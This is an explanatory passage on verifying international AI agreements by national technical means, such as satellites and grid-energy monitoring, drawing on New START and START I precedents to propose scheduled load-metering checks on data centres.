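*Verification methods for international AI agreements* uses "national technical means" for methods that a country can use with little or no access granted by the country it suspects. Countries can use satellites to look for cooling equipment and heat. They can also track energy use with devices that measure activity on the grid or with grid data obtained by espionage. Economists have similarly compared energy consumption with reported growth to question China's economic figures.

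A country can start such observation before any agreement exists, and its rival can't end it by expelling inspectors. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and stopped sharing telemetry. The United States still judged that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits, although it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) notes that the judgement about 2024 came from national technical means, not inspections. Unilateral observation could rule out a large violation but not a small one.

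It would probably be less precise for AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* says that an accurate energy total could provide a reasonable estimate of a site's operations, but that coarse measurements may detect only large violations. The A100 measurements by Kimpson and colleagues are a reason for more caution, because the energy per operation varied about 25-fold with the number format and data. A satellite might help to find a site and judge its size, but it measures heat, which changes too slowly to reveal the training cycle. The verifier would also have no declaration to compare with the site's work and no reference for a signature check.

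The results are also hard to use in public. Baker and colleagues describe intelligence work as more adversarial than other kinds of verification and harder for third parties to check. A government that published its evidence might reveal how it had obtained it, but otherwise it would be asking others to trust its word. The ABM Treaty protected only monitoring consistent with international law, so a similar clause would probably not cover secret sensors inside a building, such as a clamp that spies had hidden in another country's server.

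Without an agreement, no rule forbids concealment. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, New START barred each side from interfering with the other's technical means of verification. That duty lapsed when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* lists the pledge among the things that had given the United States and Russia confidence. The presidents of the United States, Russia and China agreed on 19 November to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found that there were still no negotiations on a new treaty.

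The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that these three countries will admit one another's inspectors soon. It suggests "Cooperative Technical Means", in which states would agree to monitor each other with national or commercial satellites. START I already included a limited version of this. Seven times a year, each side could ask the other to display certain mobile missile launchers or bombers in the open. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and last until 18 hours after it, which gave satellites at least six hours to take pictures.

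A data-centre version might require the operator to switch off its smoothing equipment for six hours while an agreed meter at the substation recorded the load. That would provide 72 of the five-minute recordings in which Kimpson and colleagues' detector looks for training. But START I's timetable would be far too generous, because an operator can pause a training run much faster than an army can hide a missile launcher. Stopping all training for 18 hours after each of seven requests would cost

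7 × 18 = 126 hours a year,

or about 1.4% of the operator's time. The verifier would need more frequent requests and much shorter notice, and would have to record the load before each request as well as after it, so that a sudden drop would itself be a reason to inquire.
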